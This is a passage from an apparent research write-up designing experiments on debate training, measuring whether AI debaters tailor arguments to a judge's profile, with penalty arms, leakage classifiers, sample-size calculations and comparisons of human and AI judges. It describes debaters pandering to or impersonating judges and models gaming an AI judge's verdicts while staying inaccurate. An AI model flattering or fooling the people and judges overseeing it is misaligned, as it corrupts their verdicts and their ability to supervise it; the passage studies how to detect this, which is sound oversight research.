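The difference estimates how much a debater could gain by tailoring its arguments to the judge. The experimenter should choose the best openings with one batch of votes and score them with another, or lucky votes will inflate the result. Arcadia Alignment warns that this approach can't detect habits that spread from question to question during training, such as impersonating the judge.

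### The five arms

| Arm | When the debater sees the judge profile | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | From the start | Share of the judge's votes |
| Next-token penalty | From the start | Vote share, minus λ times the difference in wording |
| Claim-level penalty | From the start | Vote share, minus λ times the difference in claims, evidence and admitted weaknesses |
| Commitment before assignment | After it locks its opening | Vote share |
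| No judge information | Never | Vote share |

The commitment arm locks only the openings. If it locked the whole transcript, the debaters would write everything without a judge profile, as in the arm with no judge information.

The experimenter should test each of the two penalties at several values of λ, such as 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. The penalties measure different things, so the same λ can be strict for one and trivial for the other. The experimenter should therefore compare the arms by their results, for example by plotting judge accuracy against the tailoring that remains. Four values for each penalty, plus three arms without a penalty, make 11 versions. Training also varies from run to run, so 1,000 debates from one run are weak evidence about the next. Three runs of each version make 33 training runs, so it makes sense to use a small model first. The experimenter should pick the best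 λ on one set of questions and report results on another.

It is unclear whether the opponent also needs to be trained. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that debating a critic that didn't learn was no better than having no critic. Arcadia Alignment found no clear benefit from optimizing the critic, but did not train any models. If the opponent never learns to point out pandering, tailoring arguments to the judge would look more effective than it is, so training both debaters seems safer.

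The experimenter should keep some judge profiles out of training for use in testing. If the training profiles vary politics and profession, the test could also vary religion or age, or reveal a trait from training through the judge's question instead of her profile. The experimenter should also test every debater with a profile in its prompt, including those trained without profiles, since they may still tailor their arguments.

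### Judge accuracy in each group

The first measure is how often each kind of judge picks the right answer, because an average over all judges can hide a loss for one kind. Suppose a penalty raises experts' accuracy from 75% to 79% and lowers lay judges' accuracy from 70% to 62%. With equal numbers of each, the average falls by only 2 points, even though lay judges' accuracy falls by 8.

The correct answers must stay out of the training reward, and the judge must never see them. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) calls this kind of check a hidden-anchor audit. Zhou trained models against an AI judge's verdicts on grade-school mathematics. According to *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, the judge passed more and more of the models' answers while their accuracy stayed flat, and judges from other model families also accepted the errors. A measure based only on judges' votes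 would miss this failure.

### Own-judge advantage

To measure own-judge advantage, the experimenter shows each transcript to both judges. As before, m_XY is the average vote share of arguments written for judge X when judge Y reads them. Then

own-judge advantage = ½ [ (m_LL − m_LR) + (m_RR − m_RL) ]

A judge's general leaning cancels out, as it does in Transformed Reward Expectation Matching. In the earlier two-judge example, the debater trained at λ = 0.10 has a win rate of 0.667 with the judge it writes for and 0.433 with the other, so its advantage is 0.233.

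This measure fails if both debaters tailor their arguments equally well, because each then wins about half the time with either judge. The experimenter can avoid this by testing every debater against the same frozen opponent, which never sees a judge profile. Only the tested debater's tailoring can then affect the result.

Arnesen and colleagues did something similar by having a second judge score their debaters. Across versions of the debater, win rates with the two judges correlated at 0.98. For consultants, who faced no opponent, the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they learned tricks that worked mainly on the judge used in training. Both judges were OpenAI models without profiles, so the result doesn't show that debate prevents debaters from tailoring arguments to a judge's values or expertise.

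### Leakage

Leakage is how well someone can guess the judge's profile from the debater's text. To measure it, the experimenter trains a classifier on transcripts labeled with the judge's profile, then tests it on transcripts from new questions. Unlike own-judge advantage, leakage can reveal tailoring that doesn't change votes.

For two equally likely profiles, the best possible guess after reading argument a is the profile under which a is more likely. This guess is right with probability

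sum over a of ½ max(π_L(a), π_R(a)) = ½ + ½ TV

where TV is the total variation distance, half the sum over a of |π_L(a) − π_R(a)|. It is 0 when the debater treats the judges alike and 1 when its arguments for them never overlap. At λ = 0.10 in the two-judge example, the debater writes argument a for L 8 times in 9 and for R once in 9, and the reverse for b. The distance is ½ (7/9 + 7/9) = 7/9, so the best possible accuracy is ½ + 7/18 = 8/9. In other words, a reader could still identify the judge 89% of the time after the penalty had halved the divergence.

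A trained classifier may miss signals, so its accuracy is a lower bound on how much the text reveals about the judge. Every debate question has to appear equally often with each judge profile, or the classifier can guess the judge from the subject. The experimenter should also remove the judge's own questions from the text.

High leakage can be harmless, since a debater that defines "externality" only for shop owners also reveals the judge. Running one classifier on the full text and another on a list of its claims and evidence helps show what the debater changed. If only the full text reveals the judge, the debater has changed its explanation, order or emphasis. If the list does too, the debater has changed the substance of its case.

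All these measures need checking before anyone relies on them. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) compares two samples from the same model to see whether its method reports a difference that isn't there. The experimenter could do the same by giving the debater one profile twice and labeling the two batches L and R. The classifier should then be right about half the time, and own-judge advantage should be near zero. The experimenter could also instruct a debater to flatter its judge, which both measures should detect.

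### How many debates

Suppose one arm's judges are right 50% of the time and another's 55%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each arm needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45] / 0.05² ≈ 1,560

independent debates, or about 1,600. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 sets the chance of missing a real difference. Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, provides free software for this calculation.

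Showing the same transcript to both judges reduces the number needed, because both tend to vote for the stronger arguments. If the two judges' votes have correlation ρ, the number needed falls to about 1 − ρ times what it would otherwise be.

| Goal | Debates per arm |
|---|---|
| Detect a 5-point difference in accuracy between two arms | 1,560 |
| The same, with a stricter threshold for ten comparisons | 2,650 |
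| Show that two arms with equal accuracy are within 5 points of each other | 1,710 |
| Detect a 5-point own-judge advantage in one arm (ρ = 0.5) | 780 |
| Detect a 5-point change in own-judge advantage between arms (ρ = 0.5) | 1,570 |

Comparing ten versions with the no-penalty arm makes it more likely that at least one will appear to win by chance, so the experimenter has to correct for the number of comparisons. When Chandrahas reanalyzed a published ranking of nine language models on 14,042 questions, three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were not significant after such a correction. The third row matters because a penalty's supporters will want to claim that it doesn't harm accuracy. To support that claim, the experimenter has to fix a margin in advance, such as 5 points, and show that the difference lies inside it. Failing to find a difference isn't enough, because a small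 experiment can miss a large harm.

The debates also have to be independent, and several debates on the same question are not. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that ignoring such groups made the uncertainty on one reading test look three times smaller than it was. Arnesen and colleagues had 433 test questions. If an experimenter ran four debates on each, and results on the same question had a correlation of 0.3, the 1,732 debates would be equivalent to about 910 independent ones. That is enough to detect a difference of 6.6 points but not 5. Using the same questions in every arm recovers some of the lost precision, because the experimenter can compare arms question by question.

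Asking the judge several times about each debate also helps. In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, sampling four answers per question halves the variance, and no number of answers cuts it by more than two thirds. By that arithmetic, a test that needed 1,560 debates would need about 650 with eight votes per debate. The extra votes average out only the judge's inconsistency, so they can't replace new questions.

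### Which results would count

The evidence for a penalty would be strong if own-judge advantage were much lower than in the no-penalty arm, including for judge profiles left out of training, while accuracy stayed the same or rose in every group of judges. The claim-level penalty also has to do better than giving the debater no judge information, which is simpler and has no λ to tune. The penalty's only clear advantage over that approach is that it lets the debater adapt its explanations to the judge, so the difference should appear mainly in lay judges' accuracy.

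Three results would count against the penalty. Lay judges' accuracy might fall by more than the chosen margin, which would suggest that the penalty had removed useful explanation. The penalty score might fall while own-judge advantage stayed the same. Or the benefit might disappear with unfamiliar profiles. If the next-token penalty failed in one of these ways and the claim-level penalty didn't, the evidence would favor choosing a better measure of difference over dropping penalties.

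Other outcomes would be weak evidence for or against the penalty. If debaters in the no-penalty arm had no own-judge advantage, the penalty would have nothing to remove. If the advantage disappeared but accuracy stayed the same, the penalty would have removed tailoring that wasn't distorting verdicts. Accuracy near 100% in every arm would mean the questions were too easy. If accuracy fell and a debater also lost more often to the frozen opponent, the result would be hard to interpret, since the penalty might have weakened its arguments in general.

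### Questions of value

An experimenter can't compute a judge's accuracy on a question like whether duty matters more than retribution, because there is no answer key. Own-judge advantage and leakage can be measured without one, so the experimenter can still tell how much a debater tailors its arguments, but not whether less tailoring leads to better verdicts.

Arcadia Alignment argues for starting with checkable tasks, because debate training that fails there will almost certainly fail on vaguer ones. This is reasonable for debate as a whole but weaker for an invariance penalty. Tailoring probably helps debaters least when the answer is easy to check, so a penalty could look useless on mathematics and still matter on moral questions. It could also succeed on factual questions and fail on moral ones, where there may be no argument that suits everyone. Kenton and colleagues call the move to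 questions without checkable answers the most critical open issue for debate training.

Instead of accuracy, an experimenter can measure how often judges change their votes after a second reading. After judge L votes, she reads the version written for judge R and votes again. If she often changes her mind, her own version probably left out something that matters to her. Some people will change their minds after reading any new text, so a comparison group should read a second argument written for L. The test is then whether a penalty reduces reversals beyond those seen in the comparison group. This is weaker evidence than accuracy, because R's version may have changed her mind with a misleading point.

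### Whether results with AI judges apply to people

Training on 1,600 debates per arm is affordable only with AI judges, but debate is also meant to help people supervise AI. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate* compares human and AI judges directly. Its debaters were copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with no debate training, and 507 people and eight AI models judged its debates and consultancies under various conditions.

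People became more accurate after reading a debate, rising from 41.3% to 57.6%. They started below half because the researchers had chosen the topics and judges so that about half began with the false general belief. A single consultant didn't help them. AI judges gave mixed results even on the same questions:

| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
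| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 was not statistically significant. The AI judges had probably learned many of the answers in training, so debate could add less.

The judges with assigned beliefs matter more for a test of tailoring. The researchers told some AI judges to hold the false general belief. Claude Sonnet 4 was then right 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 3.5% to 20.2%. People's beliefs were less rigid, and debate corrected far more of them than it reversed. An AI judge that sticks to its assigned profile could exaggerate the gain from tailoring by rewarding only arguments that fit the profile, or hide the gain by voting the same way whatever it reads. The instructions may have caused some of the rigidity, because judges had to both answer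 from the assigned belief and revise it for strong reasons.

The experiment did not measure tailoring, because the debaters never learned what their judges believed. It also had only about 100 people per condition. By the formula above, a comparison of two groups that size would reliably detect only differences of about 20 points or more, far more than a penalty is likely to produce.

A test with people could reuse the debates from the AI experiment. The experimenter would recruit two groups who differ in expertise or belief, and show each transcript to one person from each group. Limiting the test to three arms (no penalty, the best claim-level penalty, and no judge information) would keep it manageable. With ρ = 0.5, detecting a 5-point own-judge advantage takes 780 transcripts and 1,560 verdicts per arm, or about 4,700 verdicts in all. If each person judged five debates, that would take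 about 940 people, nearly twice as many as in the October 2026 experiment. People probably agree with one another less than AI judges do, and at ρ = 0.2 the test would need 1,250 transcripts per arm and about 1,500 people.

Human judges should vote independently. In the October 2026 experiment, discussion among judges after the debate did not improve accuracy, and weighting their separate votes by confidence gave the best result, 65.3%.

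Such a test would show whether a penalty used in training with AI judges also reduces tailoring that works on people. If the three arms ranked in the same order with AI and human judges, researchers could more confidently use AI judges to compare other penalties. If the penalty reduced own-judge advantage only with AI judges, the debaters might still be tailoring their arguments in ways that affect people but not the AI judges. The test could not show what debaters would learn from people's votes, because people would judge only after training ended.
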